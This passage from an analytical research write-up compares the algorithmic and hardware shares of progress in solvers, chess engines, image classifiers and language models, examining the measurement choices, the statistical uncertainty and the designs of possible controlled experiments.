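2. Choose a reference level well below any ceiling, which the old algorithm can reach with a practical amount of compute.
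3. Measure the growth of compute in the same way for every field. The default is hardware speed, with a doubling every two years.
4. State the period, and count both factors over all of it.
5. Divide the credit by log share.

Log shares are easiest to calculate in doublings. A 9-fold gain is 3.17 doublings, because 2^3.17 is about 9, and a 20-fold gain is 4.32 doublings.

### Own hardware and common hardware

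The table gives two sets of shares, both calculated with the same procedure. The first uses each study's own figure for compute growth, and the second uses the two-year doubling.

| Case | Period | Algorithmic gain | Study's compute growth | Share with study's figure | Share with two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | 3.17 / (3.17 + 4.32) = 42% | 3.17 / (3.17 + 9.5) = 25% |
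| Mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | 5.64 / (5.64 + 4.32) = 57% | 5.64 / (5.64 + 9.5) = 37% |
| Chess | 2013–2021 | 32× | 8× | 5 / (5 + 3) = 62% | 5 / (5 + 4) = 56% |
| ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 44× | 11× | 5.46 / (5.46 + 3.46) = 61% | 5.46 / (5.46 + 3.5) = 61% |
| Language models | 2014–2023 | 22,000× | 1,000,000× | 14.4 / (14.4 + 19.9) = 42% | 14.4 / (14.4 + 4.5) = 76% |

The solver gains come from Koch and colleagues, who ran old and new software on one computer. The chess gain comes from the Stockfish matches in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Hernandez and Brown measured the vision gain by retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy, and Ho and colleagues extrapolated the gain for language models from a fitted formula.

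The SAT solvers are missing because nobody measured how much faster the 2019 computer was than the 1999 one. In the time leap test, new solvers on the old computer did as well as old solvers on the new computer, so the algorithmic share is 50% however much faster the new computer was. If we instead assume that hardware doubled every two years, the share depends on the actual speedup. If the new computer was 20 times as fast, the share is 4.32 / (4.32 + 10), or 30%.

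Assuming the same hardware growth for every field widens most of the gaps between them. The five shares range from 42 to 62% with the studies' own figures and from 25 to 76% with the two-year doubling. Chess's lead over mixed-integer programming grows from 6 points to 18, and linear programs and language models go from a tie to 51 points apart. Two gaps shrink slightly. Linear and mixed-integer programs go from 14 points apart to 12, and ImageNet and language models go from 19 to 15 and switch order.

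The solver shares fall because doubling hardware speed every two years gives a 724-fold gain over 19 years, while Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold gain. The ImageNet share barely changes because Hernandez and Brown had already used Moore's law to get their 11-fold hardware gain. The language-model share rises because the original figure includes a huge increase in spending, which the common figure leaves out.

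### Compute that developers actually used

The third rule could count the compute that went into the systems instead of the speed of hardware. This changes little for solvers and chess engines, because the tests already compare ordinary machines of each period. It changes a great deal for neural networks, because Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold per year since 2010, mostly through higher spending.

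Its list of models puts AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and Noisy Student, an image classifier from November 2019, at 2.6 × 10²², a 55,000-fold increase in about seven years. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth of 5-fold per year since 2020.

| Case | Period | Growth in training compute | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, retrained networks | 2012–2019 | 55,000× | 44× | 5.46 / (5.46 + 15.76) = 26% |
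| ImageNet, fitted formula (nine-month halving) | 2012–2019 | 55,000× | 720× | 9.5 / (9.5 + 15.8) = 38% |
| Language models, perplexity | 2014–2023 | 1,000,000× | 22,000× | 14.4 / (14.4 + 19.9) = 42% |
| Language models, many benchmarks | one recent year | 5× | 6× | 2.58 / (2.58 + 2.32) = 53% |

The 6-fold gain in the last row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly compute growth is 4- to 6-fold, which would put the share between 50% and 56%.

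This change of measure changes the ranking of the fields. With common hardware, language models have the highest algorithmic share, followed by ImageNet, chess, mixed-integer programs and linear programs. With the compute people used, chess comes first at 62%, followed by mixed-integer programs at 57%. Linear programs and language models (measured by perplexity) tie for third at 42%, and ImageNet is last at 26%.

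Growth in training compute also depends on which models start and end the period. Epoch AI's list includes two language models from late 2014, trained with 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. PaLM, from April 2022, used 1.6 million times as much compute as the first and 8,300 times as much as the second. If the compute needed halved every 7.5 months (the rate behind the 22,000-fold gain), the algorithmic share is 37% with the first model as the starting point and 47% with the second.

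The vision result is similarly sensitive to the end date. The largest vision model on the list, from June 2022, used only 2.8 times as much compute as Noisy Student. Extending the period to that model raises the share in the second row from 38% to 43%, because the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate while compute grows more slowly.

### Is a two-year doubling realistic?

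For AI chips, the two-year doubling is close. Epoch AI found in an earlier study that the speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics processors that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the top graphics processors. With these figures, the algorithmic share for ImageNet would be 62% or 70% instead of 61%. Epoch AI's current series shows a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023, or 49% per year. With a 6-fold yearly gain from algorithms, the algorithmic share is then 82%, compared with 84% under the two-year doubling.

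The same series shows why the period should not be too short. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% per year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. With the same 6-fold algorithmic gain, the algorithmic share would be 97% at the slow rate and 72% at the fast one.

The two-year doubling fits the other fields less well. Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold gain, which is a doubling every 53 months, and hardware speed in the chess test doubled every 32 months. With the 10-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured on a fully loaded processor, the shares would be 49% for linear programs and 63% for mixed-integer ones.

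### Easier and harder targets

The share also depends on the reference level. The next table keeps the two-year doubling and compares an easier target or smaller budget with a harder target or larger budget.

| Comparison | Easier target or smaller budget | Share | Harder target or larger budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, fitted formula | 60% accuracy, halving in 7.7 months | 76% | 84% accuracy, halving in 5.35 months | 82% |
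| Language models, 2012–2023 | 10¹⁶ FLOP, 20× | 44% | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 3,360× | 68% |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, 38 months | Short games, 6× | 62% | Long games, 16× | 72% |
| CPLEX, 1997–2002 | All problems, 12× | 59% | Over 27 hours with the old version, 528× | 78% |
| CPLEX, 2002–2012 | All problems, 4.71× | 31% | Hard for the old version, up to 78.6× | 56% |

When a source gives a halving time of h months, the share is 24 / (24 + h). The other rows use each gain expressed in doublings, as before. For the small language-model budget, the share is 4.32 / (4.32 + 5.5), where 5.5 is the number of times hardware doubles in eleven years.

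In every row, the estimated contribution of algorithms is larger when the target is harder or the budget is larger. Koch and colleagues describe the same pattern for a single mixed-integer problem over time. The step from unsolvable to solved almost always comes from better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the runtime until the problem counts as easy, and after that most of the remaining speedup comes from hardware.

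The two CPLEX rows come from older studies that Koch and colleagues cite, and their harder targets probably exaggerate the difference. Analysts picked those problems because the old version was slow on them, and some of that slowness was bad luck. Reordering the rows and columns of a problem can change a solver's path and runtime. In a test with ten random orderings per problem, the old solvers varied about twice as much as the new ones running on a single thread. An old solver that had an unlucky run on a problem would do much better on a second try.

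The CPLEX figures also show that the algorithmic share depends on the period. On all problems, it is 59% for 1997 to 2002 and 31% for the following decade, for the same product and assumed hardware trend. The share therefore can't be calculated from a speedup without dates. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, puts the historic speedup of mixed-integer programming at a trillion, or about 40 doublings. If that includes hardware, the algorithmic share is 56% if the speedup took 35 years and 37% if it took 50.

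The choice of old algorithm can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers. With the two-year doubling, the algorithmic share for this series would be 59% if the old algorithm is an LSTM and zero if it is an ordinary Transformer.

Among choices that follow the second rule, the measure of compute matters most. Replacing hardware speed with training compute lowers the share by 35 points for ImageNet and 34 for language models, while a different target or budget moves the shares in the table by 6 to 25 points. If that rule is dropped, the reference level can matter more than any other choice. In Christiano's comparison of Fritz and Stockfish 8, the share is at most 36% at the 1995 level of play and approaches 100% at the 2015 level.

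### Why proteins have no entry

Protein structure prediction fails the first rule because no one has measured a fixed-performance saving. Epoch AI lists training compute of 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaFold1 and 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaFold2, a 30-fold increase. But AlphaFold2 was also more accurate, and there is no estimate of how much compute it would have needed to match AlphaFold1.

To estimate the algorithmic gain, someone could train AlphaFold2's design with less and less compute until it scored no better than AlphaFold1 on the same proteins. If it needed a tenth of AlphaFold1's compute, for example, the gain at that level of accuracy would be tenfold. Scaling up AlphaFold1 instead might never give an estimate, because the old method could level off below AlphaFold2's accuracy.

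### The same share at very different speeds

A share shows how progress divides between two factors but not how fast either grew. The yearly rates differ far more between fields than the shares do.

| Case | Gain from algorithms per year | Halving time (months) | Share with two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 12% | 72 | 25% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 23% | 40 | 37% |
| Chess | 54% | 19 | 56% |
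| ImageNet | 72% | 15 | 61% |
| Language models | 204% | 7.5 | 76% |

(The halving times for solvers are slightly shorter than those given earlier because they count 19 years instead of 20.)

The slowest halving time is almost ten times the fastest, but the highest share is only three times the lowest. At these rates, ten years of algorithmic progress would make linear programming about 3 times as efficient and language models about 67,000 times as efficient.

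When every field has the same hardware trend, the share is 24 / (24 + h), which depends only on the halving time h and so adds no information to it. The share also makes differences between fast-moving fields look smaller. If language-model algorithms improved so quickly that the compute needed halved every three weeks, their share would rise only from 76% to 97%.

Two fields can have the same share even when their algorithms improved at very different speeds. With the studies' own figures, the share is 42% for both linear programs and language models, because compute grew much faster in the field where algorithms also improved much faster.

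High rates measured over short periods need particular care. Hernandez and Brown report that after two months OpenAI could retrain its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute, which implies a halving time of 25 days. They set this case apart because it reflects one research group's work over a short time. The 61-fold saving they report in machine translation took three years, which gives an algorithmic share of 80% under the two-year doubling. That is well above the share for their ImageNet result, so image classification may not represent AI as a whole.

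### Do algorithms and hardware contribute about equally?

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and hardware contribute roughly equally to progress in computer vision, and they cite similar results for solvers and chess. Ho and colleagues also describe algorithmic advances across computer science as on par with those in hardware.

The studies' own figures support this, with algorithms' share of progress between 42 and 62% in all five cases. With a common hardware trend, only chess and ImageNet stay near half. Algorithms then contribute a quarter of the progress in linear programming and three-quarters in language models. Counting training compute instead lowers ImageNet's share to 26%. The near-equality therefore depends on using each field's own measure of compute.

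A log scale also makes it easy for two factors to count as contributing "about equally." Each factor's share stays between a third and two-thirds unless one doubles more than twice as often as the other. For language models, an algorithmic share of 42% means that compute grew 45 times as much as algorithmic efficiency did over nine years.

The claim is weaker still outside the fields that researchers chose to study. With the two-year doubling, the median improvements in Sherry and Thompson's survey correspond to shares of 14%, 29% and 42% for problems of a thousand, a million and a billion items. For the many algorithm families that barely improved, the share is close to zero.

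Estimates for chess conflict. A 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, found hardware roughly twice as important as software, which puts the algorithmic share at about a third. The Stockfish test, which covers only eight recent years, puts it at 56 to 62%.

### For and against a common standard

The main argument for a standard is that, without one, two fields may appear to differ only because their progress was calculated differently, as is the case for mixed-integer programs and language models. A stated procedure also makes errors easier to find, because readers can redo the calculation.

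Solvers provide the strongest argument against a common hardware trend. A new computer bought in 2020 did not give a 724-fold speedup on an old linear program, because much of the progress in hardware came from extra cores and graphics processors, which most of the old solvers could not use. Even new solvers benefit less than they might, because extra cores let a solver examine more branches at once, while better algorithms try to remove the branches. Of the 339 mixed-integer problems that Koch and colleagues used, the old solvers finished two without branching and the new ones finished 25. Extra cores help little on problems solved this way.

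Another objection is that the log share assumes algorithms and compute multiply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* writes this as C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute, and argues that it is wrong for AI because past algorithmic progress mostly favoured large budgets. If so, no single share is right for both a small laboratory and a frontier developer.

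The second rule also has a drawback. It allows only targets that the old algorithm can reach, so it leaves out the 149 problems that only new solvers could finish, which Koch and colleagues consider the most impressive part of the progress. The reference levels also cannot be assumed equivalent across fields, because there is no way to tell whether AlexNet's accuracy is as easy a target for an image classifier as a draw with Stockfish 13 is for a chess engine.

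Most of these objections apply to publishing a single standardized share. They apply less to a standard for reporting the inputs, from which readers could calculate whichever share they need. For ImageNet, the report would list a 44-fold reduction from 2012 to 2019 in the training compute needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy. It would also state that, over the same period, hardware became about 11 times as fast and the largest training runs grew 55,000-fold.

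## Whether differences between fields exceed the error

A gap of 15 percentage points between two fields' algorithmic shares means little if either share could be off by that much. The studies that fitted formulas to image classifiers and language models give confidence intervals for the halving time. The tests of solvers and chess engines have no comparable intervals, but we can work out how large their errors would have to be to account for a difference.

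### Why the intervals are lopsided

Both studies use the bootstrap. For the 124 image classifiers, it works as follows:

1. Draw 124 classifiers at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the formula to this resample and calculate the halving time.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

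Erdil and Besiroglu report a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with an interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. They drew only 100 resamples, so the two or three most extreme results determine each end of the interval. In some versions of their formula, 2 to 5% of resamples led to very different coefficients, which is enough to move an end a long way. They give the confidence level as 95% in the abstract and the table of coefficients, but the text twice describes the coefficients' intervals as 90%. If 90% is also right for the halving time, its standard error is 19% larger than it would be at 95%.

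The interval extends 5 months below the mean and 16 months above it because halving time is inversely proportional to growth rate. Slowing the rate from 1 to 0.5 per year (on a log scale) adds 8 months to the halving time, and slowing it again to 0.25 adds another 17. The estimated rate is 1.01, with a less lopsided interval of 0.25 to 2.15. In ratio terms, the halving-time interval is nearly symmetric, with its ends at the mean divided by 2.5 and the mean multiplied by 2.8.

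| Estimate | Halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 8.95 | 3.55–25.4 |
| Language models, main formula | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 |
| Language models, adjusted for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0–17.1 |
| Language models, ten best formulas | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 |
| Language models, updated data | 7.6 | 2.0–20.5 |

The first three language rows come from Ho and colleagues. The interval for the ten best formulas is wider because it includes uncertainty about the form of the formula, which a bootstrap of one formula leaves out. The last row is converted from a later Epoch AI estimate of a 3-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

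### Two trends that rise together

When compute grows steadily over time, as in the chess record, it is strongly correlated with date, a problem called collinearity. A regression can then estimate the effect of compute only from systems that used more or less of it than was usual for their date.

If a time trend accounts for a fraction R² of the variation in log compute, the standard error of compute's estimated effect is 1/√(1 − R²) times what it would be if compute varied as much but had no time trend. Thompson and colleagues report this R² for their fields.

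| Field | R² of log compute on year | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| Chess | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| Oil exploration | 0.94 | 4.1 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.98 | 7.1 |

To make up for a factor of 2.9, a chess study would need about eight times as many programs.

The language formula has a second problem of this kind. Time appears in it twice, and neither yearly coefficient is significant alone. If their errors were independent, the estimated growth in effective compute would be 0.96 ± 1.28 per year on a log scale (ignoring errors in the exponents), an interval that includes zero. The combined estimate is significant only because the errors offset each other.

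The estimate is much less certain with less data. When Ho and colleagues fitted only the non-Transformer models, about half the total, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8. A negative halving time means that algorithms got worse. Taken literally, this interval includes a halving time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, and excludes very long ones, which would mean almost no progress. Growth rates avoid this confusion because a rate of zero means no progress. At least 2.5% of the resamples had negative rates, so a 95% interval for the rate would include zero.

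*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids collinearity by estimating the effect of compute within model families, but three families are too few for a precise result.

### Testing the differences

Because the main intervals are roughly symmetric as ratios, it makes sense to compare the logarithms of two halving times, T₁ and T₂:

z = ln(T₁/T₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here s is the standard error of a logarithm, calculated from a 95% interval as ln(upper end/lower end)/3.92. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

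For image classifiers, s is 0.50, and for language models it is 0.29. The halving times are 8.95 months for vision and 8.4 months for language, which gives a z of 0.1, so there is no sign of a difference. But the halving time for vision could be anywhere from a third of the one for language to 3.3 times as long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines estimates from both fields into one rate. This is consistent with the data, but the data are too imprecise to show that the rates are equal.

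The next table treats the halving time for each of the other fields as exact, except in the last column. That column shows how uncertain the halving time would have to be, as a factor in either direction, for the difference to stop being statistically significant.

| Comparison | Halving times (months) | z if the second is exact | Error that removes significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and chess | 8.4 and 19 | 2.8 | 1.8× |
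| Language and mixed-integer programs | 8.4 and 40 | 5.3 | 4.3× |
| Language and linear programs | 8.4 and 72 | 7.3 | 7.9× |
| Vision and chess | 8.95 and 19 | 1.5 | not significant |
| Vision and mixed-integer programs | 8.95 and 40 | 3.0 | 3.1× |
| Vision and linear programs | 8.95 and 72 | 4.2 | 6.3× |

The difference between language models and chess engines is not robust, because the newer Stockfish test gives a halving time of 9.5 months in long games, almost the same as for language models.

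The difference between language models and mixed-integer solvers is much more certain. A 4.3-fold error in the solvers' halving time would put it as low as 9.4 months or as high as 170, which would mean a speedup over 19 years of 20 million or 2.5, compared with the measured 50. Sampling error is far smaller. Even if speedups on individual problems typically differed from the average by a factor of 30, the average over 105 problems would be uncertain only by a factor of about 2, which puts the halving time between 35 and 49 months.

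The treatment of unsolved problems matters more. Koch and colleagues' average speedup with the heaviest penalty for unsolved problems, 8,125-fold, shortens the halving time to 17.5 months. If taken as exact, that is still significantly longer than the halving time for language models. Bixby's figure, which multiplies the speedups of successive CPLEX releases, shortens it to 13 months, which is within the interval for language models. But multiplying the speedups inflates the total, so this is weak evidence that solvers and language models progressed equally fast.

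The interval for language models is wider with the ten best formulas or the updated data, so a smaller error in the solver figure, about threefold, would remove the difference.

### Carrying the interval into the share

If compute doubles every d months and algorithms halve the compute needed every h months, algorithms account for d/(d + h) of the growth in effective compute, measured in logs. For language models, with compute doubling every six months, the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for h gives a share of 30 to 57%.

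| Case | Compute doubles every | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, main formula | 6 months | 42% | 30–57% |
| Language, ten best formulas | 6 months | 43% | 25–80% |
| Vision, fitted formula | 5.4 months | 38% | 18–60% |
| Language, main formula | 24 months | 74% | 63–84% |
| Vision, fitted formula | 24 months | 73% | 49–87% |

These intervals treat the growth of compute as known exactly.

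With each study's own figure for compute growth, the share is 42% for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer ones. The linear share is in the middle of the main language interval and the mixed-integer share is at its upper end, so neither clearly differs from the share for language models. With a two-year doubling for every field, the solver shares fall to 25% and 37%, far below the language interval of 63 to 84%. The large difference in the speed of algorithmic progress therefore leads to a clear difference in share only if the same hardware trend is applied to both fields.

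### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

A bootstrap cannot detect an error that affects every resample in the same way. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes one that could completely change the language result. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that all developers have equally good algorithms at any time, but some have better ones and probably know this from small experiments before they decide how much data and compute to use.

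The bias can go in either direction. Developers with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, in which case the regression attributes to data some of the gains that came from algorithms. Or they may need less data to stay ahead, which makes data look less useful than it is and exaggerates algorithmic progress.

Whitfill derives the size of the bias for a simplified case in which only data limits performance:

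bias = −(r + g) × c / (v + c)

- r is the true yearly growth in data efficiency, and g is the yearly growth of datasets, both on a log scale.
- v is the variance in log dataset size that remains after removing the time trend.
- c is the covariance between log dataset size and the hidden quality of a developer's algorithms.

Collinearity makes this worse. If datasets follow the time trend closely, v is small, and the same correlation with hidden quality causes a larger bias.

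Whitfill then simulated data with a true growth rate of 45% per year, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

A second argument suggests a much larger error. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that they overstate progress about ninefold. The halving time would then be about 76 months instead of 8.4, longer than for mixed-integer solvers. Writing for Epoch AI, a researcher who co-wrote the original study calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

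The ninefold figure doesn't fit Whitfill's own model. The observations fix the total yearly fall in loss, so if dataset growth accounts for more of it, algorithms account for less. Raising the exponent from 0.04 to 0.37 would make algorithmic progress negative if datasets grew by more than about 11% per year, and language datasets grew much faster than that. Most of the gap between the exponents probably has another cause. Ho and colleagues point out that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws have similar slopes, so it is hard to distinguish a small exponent from a large one with their data.

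A smaller bias could still make the difference from mixed-integer solvers statistically insignificant. If Ho and colleagues overstate the rate of progress by a factor of 2.7, that would be enough even if the solver figure is exact, but the twofold overstatement in Whitfill's simulation would not.

Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers can assign compute or algorithms at random, or find something that changes a developer's compute without affecting its algorithms, such as a delayed delivery of chips. Gundlach and colleagues come close to the first remedy because they chose the compute budgets for both their LSTMs and their Transformers. Tests that run old and new solvers or chess engines on one machine also come close, so they are free of this bias, although they lack formal confidence intervals.

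### Other errors outside the intervals

The choice of reference level can change an estimate almost as much as sampling error does. Ho and colleagues tried three reference models and got halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months, a range almost as wide as their confidence interval.

Missing and inaccurate compute figures are another source of error. The five protein systems with usable figures may not be typical. When a vision paper didn't report how efficiently its chips ran, Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed they ran at 30% of their maximum speed. Random errors in compute tend to make its estimated effect too small, which makes algorithmic progress look faster. Every resample contains the same errors, so the bootstrap doesn't account for this bias either.

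Published results also overrepresent successes, because researchers rarely publish a new design that performs worse than the old one. The two studies then selected among the published models. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three of the top models from each paper, and Ho and colleagues favoured the models with the lowest perplexity when a paper listed ten or more. If researchers tried more designs each year and published only the best, the published results would improve faster than the typical design.

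Models from the same paper share code, data and test procedures, so three of them provide less information than three from separate papers. If every paper contributes three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is half the number of models, and the true standard error is 41% larger than an ordinary bootstrap gives. Ho and colleagues modelled this correlation and got similar results, so it doesn't seem to be a serious problem for their estimate. Resampling whole papers instead of single models would be a simple way to check the vision estimate.

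The comparison covers only five fields, and researchers did not choose them at random. A significant difference between language models and mixed-integer solvers is therefore weak evidence of how much algorithmic progress varies across computing in general.

### What could detect a 20-point difference

Suppose the true algorithmic share is 40% in one field and 60% in another. If compute grows equally fast in both, algorithms double effective compute 2.25 times as often in the second. With errors as large as those in the vision and language estimates, a study would detect this difference less than 30% of the time.

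An 80% chance of detecting the difference between vision and language would require knowing each halving time to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, that would take about 750 image classifiers and 480 language models instead of 124 and 231. The additional systems would have to be independent, and they would not reduce selection bias.

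A controlled experiment would be better:

1. Choose a period and several old and new systems from different developers in each field.
2. Set mid-range performance targets before seeing any results.
3. Run or train every system at several compute budgets, count the operations, and repeat runs that involve chance.
4. Find the compute that each system needs to reach each target.
5. Calculate the log share with the same measure of compute growth in both fields.

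Setting one target at the old systems' original performance limits the compute required, because the new systems need less to reach it. At least one harder target is needed to test whether the gain depends on scale.

The number of systems needed depends on how much they vary. Over a period in which compute grew 32-fold, algorithmic shares of 40% and 60% correspond to algorithmic gains of 10-fold and 180-fold. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among language models implies a standard deviation of about two doublings for one model and three for the gain between an old and a new one. If other fields vary as much, the experiment needs about nine old and nine new systems per field. Testing that many is easy for chess engines and solvers, whose old versions still run, but expensive for neural networks, which researchers would have to retrain.

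Researchers should also test their analysis on artificial data with a known answer. The Rosetta Stone paper did this for a method of detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress. The method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. A similar test on simulated data with equal shares in both fields would show how often a planned comparison finds a 20-point difference that isn't there.
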